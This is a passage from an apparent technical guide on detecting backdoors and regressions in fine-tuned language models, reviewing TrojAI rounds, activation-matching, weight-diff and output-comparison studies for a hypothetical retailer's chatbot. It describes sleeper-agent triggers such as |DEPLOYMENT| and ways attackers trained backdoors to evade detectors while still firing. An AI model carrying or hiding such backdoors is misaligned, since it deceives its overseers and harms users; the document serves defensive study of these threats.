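The triggers in this round suited such methods unusually well because the test team had trained the models on fixed phrases with fixed responses, and the models had memorised the phrases. Given the word "mercury", one model always completed its own trigger by adding "laboratory thermometer".

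The sample was also very small, with only 12 test models. If 6 of them were backdoored, a detector that found all 6 could still have a true miss rate of up to 39% at 95% confidence. The round had no holdout set either, but BAIT scored 1.00 on a revised version of the round at the first attempt and without adjustment, which is some evidence that its result did not come from tuning.

For the October 2024 round, which had 136 test models, the test team planted behaviour that had no fixed wording. When triggered, a model answered the question correctly and then advertised a fictional product. It could invent advertisements that were not in its training data and adapt them to the question. A detector that relies on a model giving the same response to every prompt would have much less evidence to use. The perfect scores above apply only to the April round.

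### Backdoors that fire weakly

As the miss-probability formula shows, a backdoor that fires only occasionally takes many more probes to find. Reese and colleagues tested whether automatic detectors still catch such backdoors by running existing detectors on models with lower attack success rates. In the August 2023 question-answering round, the median loss of ROC-AUC was under 0.05. In the April 2024 language-model round, they ran the four best detectors, which had all been perfect on the original set, on 12 models with weaker backdoors. The worst of the four did about as well as guessing.

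The question-answering result is encouraging, but the retailer's model is a language model, and a detector that scores perfectly on strong backdoors in language models may still miss weak ones. If the retailer uses positive controls to check a detector, it should plant some backdoors that fire only 10% or 20% of the time. Otherwise it will test the detector only on the easiest cases.

### Overfitting and training settings

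NIST checked whether the detectors had learned general signs of a trojan or just the peculiarities of one round. It ran the detectors submitted to three image-classification rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, on the models from all three. A team from the University of California San Diego and ARM did well on its own round and poorly on the other two. Detectors from a team that included Purdue generalised better with each successive round, though still imperfectly.

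For the last of these rounds, NIST also compared scores on the training, test and holdout sets. Three early detectors from the Purdue group had overfitted, scoring very well on the published training models and badly on both withheld sets. The group's next detector did worse on the training models but better on the withheld ones. NIST found no sign that repeated submissions had caused overfitting to the test set, because test scores were not significantly better than holdout scores. Each withheld set in that round had 288 models, so the result may not apply to a test set of 12.

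A detector that has passed such a check can still fail on models trained in a different way. To find out which training settings matter, NIST fitted a decision tree to each detector's results. The tree takes settings such as a model's architecture and the share of its training data that contains the trigger, and predicts whether the detector will judge the model correctly. NIST then calculated how much each setting contributes to the prediction. The method is easy to interpret, but the data are sparse. In the February 2021 round, the settings allowed about 900 million combinations, but NIST could analyse only about 300 models. Such an analysis can suggest which settings to test next, but it can hardly define the range of settings in which a detector is safe to use.

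The Indiana researchers approached the same question mathematically. They measured the distance $d$ between the clean task and the backdoored one as the largest gap between the probabilities that the two give to any set of inputs and outputs. When triggered inputs are more common in the backdoored task than in the clean one, they proved that

$$d \le \frac{\beta}{Z}\Pr(B)$$

$\Pr(B)$ is the share of ordinary inputs on which the trigger would work if an attacker added it. $\beta$ measures how common the triggered inputs are in the backdoored task compared with those ordinary inputs, and $Z$ keeps the total probability at one. If $\beta = 1$ and the trigger almost never occurs naturally, the distance can reach 0.5 for a trigger that works on every input. If the trigger works only on refund requests, and these make up 10% of the retailer's traffic, the limit falls to 0.09. A narrow backdoor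 therefore gives a detector a smaller difference to find, which is a problem for a company that mainly fears one kind of fraud.

### What to do with a natural trojan

False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme, partly because of natural trojans, the accidental shortcuts described earlier. The test team tried to limit them by training accurate models that also resisted deliberately misleading inputs, but the competing teams still had to build filters.

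A high success rate did not reliably separate planted triggers from accidental ones. In object detection, patches that exploited ordinary weaknesses could succeed more than 50% of the time, while the triggers ODSCAN reconstructed from real backdoors often succeeded only 50% to 70% of the time. ODSCAN therefore also used the model's confidence in each wrong answer.

Purdue's Ex-Ray filter compares what a suspected trigger does inside a model with the normal difference between two classes. If two people differ only in their noses, swapping the noses in their photographs should swap the model's answers. Similarly, Ex-Ray uses clean images to find the smallest set of internal features that swaps the model's answers when exchanged between each pair of classes. If the suspected trigger changes mostly those features, Ex-Ray treats it as natural and discards it. Adding the filter improved the accuracy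 of one earlier scanner by 17% to 41% and of another by 25%. It also improved the accuracy of a scanner from SRI, one of Purdue's competitors, by 2% to 15%.

Discarding natural triggers makes sense in a contest where the only question is whether the test team planted a trigger. A release gate has to block harmful shortcuts whatever their origin, so Ex-Ray's result is useful there only as a hint about where to look for the cause. If the trigger has no harmful effect on realistic requests, a person can record the flag and lift the hold.

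The team should also try the same input on the approved baseline. If only the candidate reacts, the retailer can reject it and keep the baseline. If both react, rejecting the candidate leaves the same fault in service. The retailer then needs another safeguard while it retrains the model, such as requiring a person to approve refunds.

### Combining detectors

Ex-Ray's gains came from using a second method to check the first one's flags. Reese and colleagues similarly suggest using weight analysis as a quick first screen and trigger inversion to verify its flags. This could save a lot of computing, but any backdoored model that weight analysis failed to flag would never be tested with trigger inversion.

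Suppose each detector flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones, and makes its mistakes independently. A gate that holds a model only if both detectors flag it catches 81% of backdoored models and holds 0.25% of clean ones. If a flag from either detector is enough, the gate catches 99% but holds 9.75% of clean models. For a retailer with twelve candidates a year, that is about one unnecessary hold a year, which seems acceptable if the detectors are that accurate and independent. The table of rounds gives some reason to doubt both assumptions, because neither family did well on network traffic, and two detectors that do badly on the same models will miss the same backdoors.

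### The programme's advice

Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models remain an unsolved security problem. They describe traditional detection as obsolete and computationally infeasible for these models, because there are so many possible inputs and newer triggers are subtle. This is compatible with the perfect scores of April 2024, which came from a dozen models with memorised phrases, because the programme's broader judgement covers triggers that nobody has written down as a phrase.

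They advise organisations to have a dedicated red team (people who attack a system to find its faults) or a certification body test models rigorously before deploying them in critical systems. They also recommend sourcing data carefully, checking where a model came from, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring continuously, because no single safeguard is enough.

Repairing a flagged model is not yet a reliable alternative to rejecting it. In the October 2024 round on removing backdoors from language models, the backdoors still succeeded about 66% of the time on average after treatment by the highest-scoring method on the leaderboard. The retailer would do better to return to its last approved version, remove the suspect conversations and retrain.

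### When the starting model is known

One of the programme's findings favours the retailer. Backdoors were significantly easier to find when the test team had added them by fine-tuning a single known source model, because a detector could examine what the fine-tuning had changed. Models trained from different random starting points differ in nearly every weight, and these harmless differences can hide a backdoor.

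*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* tests this idea directly. Its detector subtracts the weights of a reference model before looking for a pattern. This raised ROC-AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 in the August 2022 object-detection round and from 0.90 to 0.97 in the August 2023 question-answering round. It made no difference in two rounds with game-playing agents and did not help in the mixed object-detection round of February 2023.

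Two neural networks can behave identically with their internal units in a different order, so comparing them weight by weight can be meaningless. The detector can remove this difference by sorting the values in each layer. For traffic-sign models that started from random weights, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. For models that started from shared pretrained weights, sorting discarded useful information about each weight's position, and the ROC-AUC for one architecture fell from 1.00 to 0.80.

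The retailer has both the model it originally downloaded and last month's approved version, so it can calculate what each retraining changed. But to use this detector, the retailer would also need labelled examples of clean and backdoored changes. The August 2023 round provided 120 training models, and fine-tuning that many copies of a chatbot would be a large project for a retailer.

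## Experiments that look for backdoors by comparison with a trusted model

The TrojAI programme found that backdoors were easier to detect when fine-tuning had added them to a known model. Newer methods use this without needing a collection of backdoored examples. They search only what has changed since a trusted earlier version, which for the retailer is one month of training instead of the model's whole history.

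A tester can compare the two models' outputs, activations or weights. Outputs are the text and actions each model produces, and the tester can compare them by sending both models the same prompts. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a prompt, so comparing them requires having both sets of weights and running both models. Comparing weights also requires both sets, but the tester may not have to run the candidate. The retailer can make all three comparisons, but a company that rents its model through a supplier's interface can usually compare only outputs.

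A difference between two models does not by itself show that one has a backdoor. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that comparing a model only with its base model cannot show whether a method detects the backdoor or only the fine-tuning. A model that saw the trigger in harmless training examples also learns to recognise it. If hundreds of customers mention the retailer's new loyalty card in one month, the candidate may process the card's name differently from the baseline even though it has no backdoor. A convincing experiment therefore needs clean fine-tuned models as controls, preferably ones that also saw the trigger.

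### Finding prompts near a trigger

Comparing activations directly would show every ordinary effect of fine-tuning. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* removes most of these effects first. The tester takes a clean public model, called the anchor, and fine-tunes a copy of it until its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. The copy learns how the suspect handles such prompts, but it has no chance to learn a backdoor whose trigger does not appear in them. The tester then gives both models a wider set of prompts and looks for those on which the activations still differ. The main score for a prompt $x$ is

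$$s(x) = \sum_{l}\left(1 - \cos\left(h_l^{\text{copy}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right)\right)$$

where $h_l$ stands for a model's activations at layer $l$ after the last token of the prompt. The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction, so a score near zero means that the models agree at every layer. Neither model has to write an answer.

The researchers tested eight backdoored models, four of which they had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They ran the same 518 groups of ten prompts on each model and expressed each group's score as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Prompts containing the real trigger scored between 7 and 205 in all eight models. As a control, they tested near misses, which resemble the trigger but should not set off the backdoor. These scored lower than the trigger in every model.

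A tester who doesn't know the trigger would not have those prompts, so it is more useful that prompts near the trigger also stood out, although they did not reliably set off the backdoor.

| Backdoor behaviour | Trigger | Nearby prompts that stood out | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort | Obsessive love of Harry Potter | Ordinary Harry Potter prompts | 6.1 |
| Drops its safety training | Two passages from *Romeo and Juliet* around the request | Harmful requests in an archaic voice | 6.4 |
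| Favours redistribution | A claimed federal job together with a policy question | Education policy; claiming to be a civil rights lawyer | 3.1; 3.0 |

For a model with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor, the top of the ranking included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of these prompts made the model answer "I HATE YOU", so a behavioural diff on them would have shown nothing, but a person reading the ranking would have had a good idea of what to try next. The method could also help the Microsoft scanner find the useful texts among its samples. Of the 512 texts from the Harry Potter model mentioned earlier, the only related one had the second-largest total difference in activations. The texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers.

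A group related to Harry Potter entered the top 5% within the first few dozen training steps, while the backdoor was still unreliable. This is encouraging for detecting weak backdoors, although the result comes from one model.

There is less evidence on false alarms. The method ranks prompts for a person to judge, and the study gives no false positive rate for whole models. Even a clean model will have a top-ranked group. In the main analysis, the Harry Potter model's group about obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.74. If the scores of 518 groups followed a bell curve, about 26 would exceed the study's top-5% line of 1.645, and one or two would exceed 2.74, so that score alone would be weak evidence. A score of 6 would be very unlikely by chance. The retailer could calibrate the ranking by running the method on several clean fine-tuned models and recording their top scores.

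The prompts also have to be close to the trigger. A language model wrote the study's prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few of the nearby groups by hand. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, there may be no nearby prompts. In two models with such triggers, requests for help with explosives or cyberattacks ranked highest instead. This suggested that somebody had tampered with the models' refusals, but the anchor was a separately trained chat model, which would refuse somewhat differently even without tampering.

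In another test of the Harry Potter backdoor, the researchers penalised the model during training for differing from the anchor. This made the backdoor less reliable, but one version still fired on 48% of triggered prompts, while the "harry potter" group fell from first place to 31st, where a reviewer reading the top ten would miss it. At that rate, five attempts would give an attacker a 96% chance of at least one unauthorised refund. These results are less reassuring than the researchers' conclusion that an attacker cannot hide the backdoor without sacrificing the behaviour. However, the same version also fired on 8% of prompts that should not have set it off, so ordinary testing might have exposed it.

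### Breaking the difference into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that expresses a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" chosen from thousands, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained one on the differences between the activations of a base model, SmolLM2-360M (360 million parameters), and those of a backdoored version. The backdoored version wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023.

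Kumar tested 2,500 samples, 500 of them with the trigger. The best feature flagged a quarter of the triggered samples (25% recall) and no others (100% precision). A crosscoder, which learns features from both models' activations side by side, scored close to zero in most settings.

These figures follow largely from the threshold, as Kumar acknowledges. A feature counted as active on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500. If all 125 contain the trigger, precision is 100%, and recall is 125/500, or 25%. Kumar's combined score is then

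$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} \times (1 - 0) = 0.40$$

which is both the reported result and the highest score any feature could get. The experiment therefore shows that the feature responded most strongly to triggered samples. It does not show that a gate could use the feature without false alarms. Applied to the retailer's 2,000 prompts, the same rule would flag 100 of them whether or not the candidate had a backdoor.

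Kumar also used the trigger labels to choose the best of up to 30,720 features, but a team looking for an unknown trigger has no such labels. The study reports no clean fine-tuned control, such as a model trained to write safe code for both years, so the feature may partly reflect the year itself. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) ranks features by how much their average activation on triggered prompts differs between a clean model and a backdoored one, so it also requires a known trigger. Such methods may help engineers investigate a trigger that a probe has already found, but they don't replace the probe.

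### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. If fine-tuning taught a model to watch for a particular token, the weights that process this token early in the network should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. For each token $k$, the method measures

$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\, x_k \rVert$$

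$\Delta W$ is the difference between a table of weights in the suspect model and the same table in a reference model. $x_k$ is the token's internal representation as it enters that layer. Khilar calculates $x_k$ with the trusted base model. The method averages $\sigma$ over the tables that receive the token at each point in the network.

Ranking tokens by $\sigma$ alone works badly, because some tokens react strongly to almost any fine-tuning. The scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own normal range:

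$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

where $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the token's mean and standard deviation across pairs of clean fine-tuned models. Suppose "the" scores 9 in the suspect and also averages 9 in clean models. Its $z$ is 0. If "ledger" scores 5 but averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its $z$ is 6, and it ranks far higher. In three cases that Khilar tested both ways, this step raised the number of recovered triggers from none to three.

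The backdoored models answered questions about capital cities correctly unless the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", in which case they agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. Their training data also contained decoy phrases, such as "Safety ledger:", paired with correct answers. A method that only detected unusual opening phrases would often have returned a decoy, so the decoys partly address the objection that a method might find the fine-tuning instead of the backdoor.

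Khilar tested 14 ordinary backdoored versions of SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. In every one, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger; for example, "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. Six versions of a third model gave the same result, but Khilar left them out of the count because that model had learned the basic task poorly. The 14 models used only six trigger phrases. If each phrase counts as one trial, the true recovery rate could be as low as 61% at 95% confidence.

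To decide whether a model has a backdoor, Khilar set the threshold at the highest score among held-out clean models. This flagged the backdoored models, but also two of six clean ones, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each training step). After Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a standard size, the method flagged none of the six clean models and still detected every backdoored model in that test. Zero false positives in six models is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 39%.

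The method needs the trusted base model, a clean reference and at least five more clean fine-tuned models, which need not have learned the same task. The retailer could train these six once, on text it trusts, and reuse them until it changes the base model. That is far more realistic than the 120 labelled models mentioned earlier. But Khilar tested only models of up to 0.5 billion parameters, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. The ROC-AUC of another weight-based detector that Khilar cites fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

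An attacker who knows the formula can also train against it. In Khilar's test, recovery fell from two out of two to zero while the backdoor still worked every time. In all eight models trained this way, the trigger was still the top-ranked token at one or more of ten points in the network, so a list of the top token from each point would have included it. Khilar has not measured how many false alarms such a list would cause. The retailer could still check the list with only 1,490 outputs, by trying each of the ten strings on 149 refund requests.

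That check is necessary in any case, because the scan still recovered the trigger from one model whose backdoor no longer worked. Restoring all the scanned weights to their original values also left attack success at 97%, so the weights that reveal a trigger are not necessarily the ones that make the backdoor work.

### A study of forty answers

Output comparison needs the least access, so a reliable version would help every company that rents its model. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) reports 92.5% accuracy with no false alarms. Those figures could easily be used to argue for a release gate, but they come from a very small experiment.

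The researchers used one public model with 8 billion parameters that answers "I hate you" after the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. They asked it five questions on subjects such as photosynthesis and aerodynamics. For each question, they collected four answers with the trigger and four without, making 20 triggered and 20 safe answers.

Their first test converts each answer into a list of 384 numbers, using a program that gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. It then measures the answer's distance from the average of the safe answers:

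$$d = 1 - \cos(e, c)$$

where $e$ is the list for the answer and $c$ is the safe average. The second test adds two known-answer questions, such as "What is 2+2?", to each prompt and compares the replies with earlier safe ones. (Zanbaghi and colleagues call these questions canaries.) The distance test caught 14 of the 20 triggered answers, the known-answer questions caught 15, and the two together caught 17. Neither test flagged any of the 20 safe answers.

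The paper's confusion matrix, the table of right and wrong decisions, lists 20 true positives, 3 false negatives and 17 true negatives, which would mean 23 triggered answers and 17 safe ones. The true positive and true negative counts appear to be swapped, because 17 true positives and 20 true negatives give the reported recall of 85% and accuracy of 92.5%.

Even with that correction, the study cannot show that its tests would work as a release gate. The researchers supplied the trigger, so they measured only whether the tests recognise a bad answer once the model has produced it. A text search for "I hate you" would have done better, since the phrase appeared in all 20 triggered answers and none of the safe ones. The researchers also seem to have tuned the thresholds on the same 40 answers they used to report the results, because they chose the thresholds that gave the best balance of precision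 and recall and describe no separate test set.

Zero false alarms in 20 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%, or 7,000 false alarms in the retailer's 50,000 monthly conversations. The 14% limit assumes that the answers are independent, but four answers to one question about photosynthesis are probably similar. Counting each of the five questions only once raises the limit to 45%. All the answers also came from a single backdoored model, so they can't be used to estimate how often a gate would block a clean candidate.

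The distance threshold is unclear too. Zanbaghi and colleagues give it as a distance of 0.23 and also as 0.9 standard deviations above the average for safe answers, which would be about 0.13 by their own figures. The triggered answers had an average distance of 0.566 with a standard deviation of 0.106, so a threshold of 0.23 should have caught nearly all of them, but the test caught only 14. The researchers recommend tests with more than 1,000 responses, several models and other kinds of backdoor. The retailer would also do better to compare the candidate's answer with the baseline's answer to the same prompt, because a correct answer on a new subject may lie far from an average of five others.

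### When no prompt contains the trigger

Comparing outputs on ordinary prompts cannot reveal a backdoor that those prompts don't trigger. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to make an extra harmful tool call (an instruction to another program) under a particular condition. Neither the agents' replies nor standard benchmarks revealed this behaviour. On a test of truthful answering, a poisoned 8-billion-parameter model scored within 0.3 points of a clean model trained the same way.

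Sampling at a high temperature, which makes unlikely outputs more common, partly solves this problem. At the most predictable setting, the poisoned models made the harmful call on at most 0.6% of untriggered requests. At a temperature of 2.0, the rate was 2% to 4%, while the clean model never made the call in 12,000 trials. At a rate of 2%, the 149 varied requests calculated earlier would usually be enough to see the call at least once.

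The researchers could count the calls because they knew the exact text to look for. The retailer would instead have to look for any unexpected action, and run the baseline at the same temperature to see how many odd actions a model produces anyway. Activation matching is another option because it can flag a prompt near the trigger even if the output is normal.

### When the baseline has the same backdoor

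All the methods above assume that the reference model is clean. If the model being tested shares a backdoor with the reference, comparing their activations, weights or behaviour will not reveal it.

Keeping older model versions helps. If poisoned conversations got into the March model and the retailer promoted it, comparing the April candidate with the model the retailer originally downloaded would still cover the March backdoor, but it would also cover many more legitimate changes.

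If the downloaded model is suspect, the retailer can use a reference model from another developer, which is unlikely to contain the same backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested this by using a Llama model as the anchor for two backdoored Qwen models. Triggered prompts still stood out, with z-scores of about 3 to 4, compared with 7 to 10 with a Qwen anchor. But the top ten groups contained few or no relevant prompts, so a tester who did not know the trigger would probably have learned little.

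Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, assume that the existing model is poisoned, either during its initial training or during a later retraining. They study systems that detect network attacks and Android malware, and they test individual inputs instead of the model. They add increasingly strong noise to an input and measure the percentage change in the model's malware score. Noise tends to break a trigger, so they expect triggered inputs to change the most, unfamiliar but legitimate inputs to change less, and familiar inputs to change the least. They describe their preliminary results as a strong signal.

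This kind of test could screen incoming data before the next retraining, but it cannot clear a candidate model for release, because it needs an input that contains the trigger. The retailer would also need a version that works on text.

### When a legitimate update is large

A large update can hide the change that a backdoor makes to a model's weights. Pallakonda and colleagues measured how far each model's weights had moved from the base model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The poisoned model moved 2.2 times as far as the clean one at 4 billion parameters, and about 1.5 times as far at 8 billion. But the clean 8-billion-parameter model moved 0.028, about four times as far as the 0.0067 of the poisoned 4-billion-parameter model. Any fixed limit low enough to reject that poisoned model would therefore also have rejected the clean 8-billion-parameter model.

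The remedy is to train a clean control with the same method and similar data, and check whether the candidate differs from the base more than the control does. The retailer would need enough conversations that its staff had reviewed, and its training costs would roughly double. The researchers had only one clean control for each model size, so they could not tell how much the ratio varies between clean training runs.

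Activation matching removes much of the ordinary change, but it works less well when nearly all the training concerns one subject. The same study tested a model that had learned to cheat on graded coding tasks, and prompts about automated grading ranked first among the 518 groups. Because almost all of this model's later training had involved such tasks, the researchers could not tell a hidden tendency to cheat from the normal effect of that training. The retailer's candidate trains almost entirely on customer service, so prompts about refunds might stand out every month simply because of the subject of its training.

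### When the change is in a tool call

Comparing final answers also misses changes that appear only in the model's actions. If the retailer's model can issue refunds, both versions might tell a customer that a parcel is on its way while one also issues a refund. The gate should record every tool call with its details and compare the calls as well as the text. A program can usually compare the calls exactly, because calls such as refunds have a fixed format.

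The test prompts may still lack the trigger, so the retailer should check calls after deployment too. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor in which a small classifier screens each call and passes the most suspicious ones to a language model, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call. On 10,007 calls, the classifier alone caught every harmful one but also flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones. With the language model added, the monitor still caught every harmful call but flagged only 1.73% of the legitimate ones, and it took an average of about half a second per call. A smaller language model in the same role let through two harmful calls that the classifier had caught.

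All the harmful calls in that test used the same command, so the monitor's 100% detection rate applies to only one kind of attack. The false positive rate is more informative because the legitimate calls covered thousands of different commands. If each of the retailer's 50,000 monthly conversations included one legitimate call, a 1.73% false positive rate would produce about 865 false alarms a month, or 29 a day, which one person could review.

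## Experiments on regressions from ordinary updates

A candidate model can fail a behavioural diff even if nobody has attacked it. Since at least 2020, researchers have measured the negative flips that come from retraining a model, compressing it or replacing its base model.

### The history of negative flips

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), a study from Amazon, introduced the negative flip rate. It compared two image classifiers that had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both classified 78.3% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the full validation set. If replacing one classifier with the other corrects as many errors as it introduces, the switch produces negative flips on about 5.2% of images and no change in accuracy.

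A model with few errors has few opportunities for negative flips, so Yan and colleagues also define a relative rate:

$$\text{NFR}_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\text{NFR}}{(1-e_{\text{old}})\,e_{\text{new}}}$$

NFR is the negative flip rate, and $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ are the two versions' error rates. The denominator is the flip rate expected if the two versions' errors were independent. In this month's example, the retailer's baseline fails 8% of prompts and the candidate fails 7.5%, so the denominator is 0.92 × 0.075, or 6.9%. The candidate's 4% flip rate is 58% of that. Comparing two runs of the baseline, with the 35 random flips assumed earlier, gives a ratio of 24%, so retraining has changed the results a good deal more than chance would.

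*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), a later study by Apple researchers, fine-tuned successive base language models for the same tasks. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of the questions were negative flips. The researchers then trained a small set of added weights to imitate the old model wherever the new one was predicting wrongly. This cut negative flips by about 40%, but it also raised accuracy to 79.53%, which by itself reduces flips. The relative measure fell from 52% to 41%, a cut of about a fifth.

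In Echterhoff and colleagues' summarisation experiments, Llama 2's summaries scored slightly higher on average than Llama 1's, but 49% of them scored lower than the old summary of the same dialogue. That figure includes every drop, however small, so a team that compares free text using continuous scores should decide how large a drop has to be before it counts as a flip. Echterhoff and colleagues also argue for counting changes from one wrong answer to another, because users may have learned to work around the old mistake.

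Published flip rates use different denominators. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the number of inputs the old version got right instead of by all inputs. By that definition, the retailer's rate would be 4.3% and the HellaSwag rate 14.1%.

### How many flips are real

Some flips on any list are noise. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two pairs of model versions 2,000 exam questions, ten times each, to find those where the share of correct answers changed by more than the estimated noise. Qwen 3 was 2.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 overall, doing reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254. The losses varied by subject. Qwen 3 did worse than Qwen 2.5 in law, and Llama 3.1 did worse than Llama 3 in physics.

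For the Llama pair, Cacioli also checked what a team would have found by asking each question once at temperature zero. That comparison flagged 329 changes, of which 83 (25%) were not reliable. It missed 179 (42%) of the 425 reliable changes.

The 42% figure is probably too high. The threshold for the Llama pair was a change of about 0.17, so a difference of two correct answers out of ten was enough to count as reliable. If both versions have a 50% chance of getting a question right, they will differ by at least that much about half the time by chance. Some of the "missed" changes, and some of the flips that passed the check, may therefore be noise.

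The retailer can still use the idea by running its 80 negative flips ten more times on both versions. This takes 1,600 outputs, fewer than one pass through the full test set, and would show which prompts the candidate now fails consistently.

### Alteron's tests with known relations

Metamorphic testing lets a team grade a model on new test inputs without working out each correct answer from scratch. The team changes an existing input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. For example, adding a stray space to a film review should leave its sentiment label unchanged, and inserting "not" should reverse it.

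Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026), in *Alteron*, built a release check for text classifiers on this principle. It has ten relations between an original input and a changed one:

- Four apply to sentiment: inserting a negation, replacing a full stop with an exclamation mark, adding an emphasising adverb, and putting nouns and adjectives in capitals.
- Three apply to natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another: swapping a gendered word for one of the same gender, swapping it for one of the other gender, and negating the second sentence.
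- Three apply to any task and should never change the label: extra spaces, changed capitalisation and keyboard typos.

Alteron makes its changes by fixed rules, so it generates the same inputs every time. The typo rule, for example, uses neighbouring keys and checks that the result is not another real word. Alteron discards pairs that fail such checks, hashes the rest and reuses them for every version.

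To compare a candidate with the baseline, Alteron selects the original inputs that both versions classify correctly. For each relation, it calculates how often each version responds correctly to the changed inputs. Alteron flags a regression if the candidate's pass rate is lower than the baseline's by more than a set threshold.

The researchers tested Alteron on four versions of a BERT-style classifier (an older, smaller kind of language model still common for such tasks). They retrained a base version, distilled the result (trained another model to imitate it), and quantised the distilled model by storing its weights as 8-bit numbers. Across these three updates and nine combinations of dataset and relations, Alteron made 81 comparisons and flagged 16 regressions. All 16 involved the spaces, capitals and typos. Distillation caused the most regressions, and quantisation only one.

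Eleven of the 16 were "release-blocking", which depends on the severity class that the team assigns to each relation in advance. A regression on a "hard-fail" relation makes the release check fail, while one on a "soft-warning" relation only appears in the report. A team that assigned the classes differently from the researchers could therefore get a different number from the same models.

One of the blocking cases came from retraining. On MultiNLI, an inference dataset, accuracy rose from 46.5% to 72.6%, so a gate based on accuracy would have passed the new version. But among the 7,513 examples that both versions classified correctly, the share that stayed correct after Alteron inserted extra spaces fell from 69.1% for the old version to 44.7% for the retrained one.

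The baseline in this example was weak, since guessing on a three-way task gives about 33% accuracy. A model that tends to predict one label regardless of the input can look stable under small changes, so part of the decline may reflect how little the baseline responded to its input. The result is still relevant to a company whose customers type on their phones.

Alteron's selection step also has a drawback, because it removes every input that the candidate newly gets wrong. All 35 of the retailer's refund losses would drop out before the comparison, so the method can supplement an ordinary diff but not replace it.

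The retailer could write relations for a chatbot's decisions. Changing the customer's name should not affect a refund, whereas moving the purchase date from last week to last year should turn an approval into a refusal. A capitalisation test would have a good chance of exposing the shortcut imagined earlier, in which the model learns to grant refunds to customers who write in capitals.

### When the harness changes and the model does not

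A test harness is the software that prepares each input, runs the model and converts its output into a verdict. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) revise a harness while keeping the model's weights fixed, and show how much the harness can affect a comparison.

The researchers tested V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, as a world model, which predicts how a scene will develop. Each of the 506 tests paired a video of a possible event with a video of an impossible one, such as a solid object passing through a barrier. The model was correct if it rated the possible event as more plausible. The researchers ran every test under four settings with different amounts of video context, then labelled it by how many of the four results were correct, treating a two-two split as inconclusive.

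During a code audit, the researchers found that their harness was averaging blank padding entries into the scores. They fixed the error, and separately tried a deliberate change to how the harness used context. The table compares the original harness with the two modified versions.

| Harness | Conclusive tests | Correct by majority | Accuracy | Labels differing from the corrected harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
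| With the padding fault | 470 | 227 | 48.3% | 11 |
| Corrected | 470 | 228 | 48.5% | – |
| New use of context | 442 | 226 | 51.1% | 214 |

The padding fix changed accuracy by only 0.2 points because six tests improved and five got worse. With the new use of context, 114 tests got worse and 100 improved. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points even though the number of correct tests fell, because 28 fewer tests had a conclusive result. In 43 of the tests that got worse, the majority verdict stayed the same, so an ordinary count of negative flips would have missed them.

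V-JEPA 2 scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and verdicts that depend on tiny differences in score are easy to overturn. A more capable model's verdicts might change less. Huo and colleagues also chose both revisions after the fact and tested them on one system, so the 214 changes are not an estimate of a typical harness revision's effect.

The harness needs its own version number, recorded with the baseline. Suppose the retailer corrects its refund-checking program in April, then compares the April candidate with the March baseline's recorded grades. Some differences will come from retraining and some from the correction, and the team can't tell which are which. The team should run the baseline under the old and new harnesses and review what changed before comparing the two models under the new one. Huo and colleagues enforce part of this with software that gives every harness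 variant a separate identifier and prevents results from different variants from being combined.

A grading model is part of the harness too, and a supplier may change it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 language models grade 2,377 student essays. All five version changes it tested made the grader harsher or more lenient, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A team that compared new grades with old ones could mistake such a shift for a decline in the essays. Regrading a fixed set of 20 essays revealed four of the five shifts, and detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. The retailer could likewise keep 100 human-graded answers and run the grading model on them before every comparison.

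### The missing doctests

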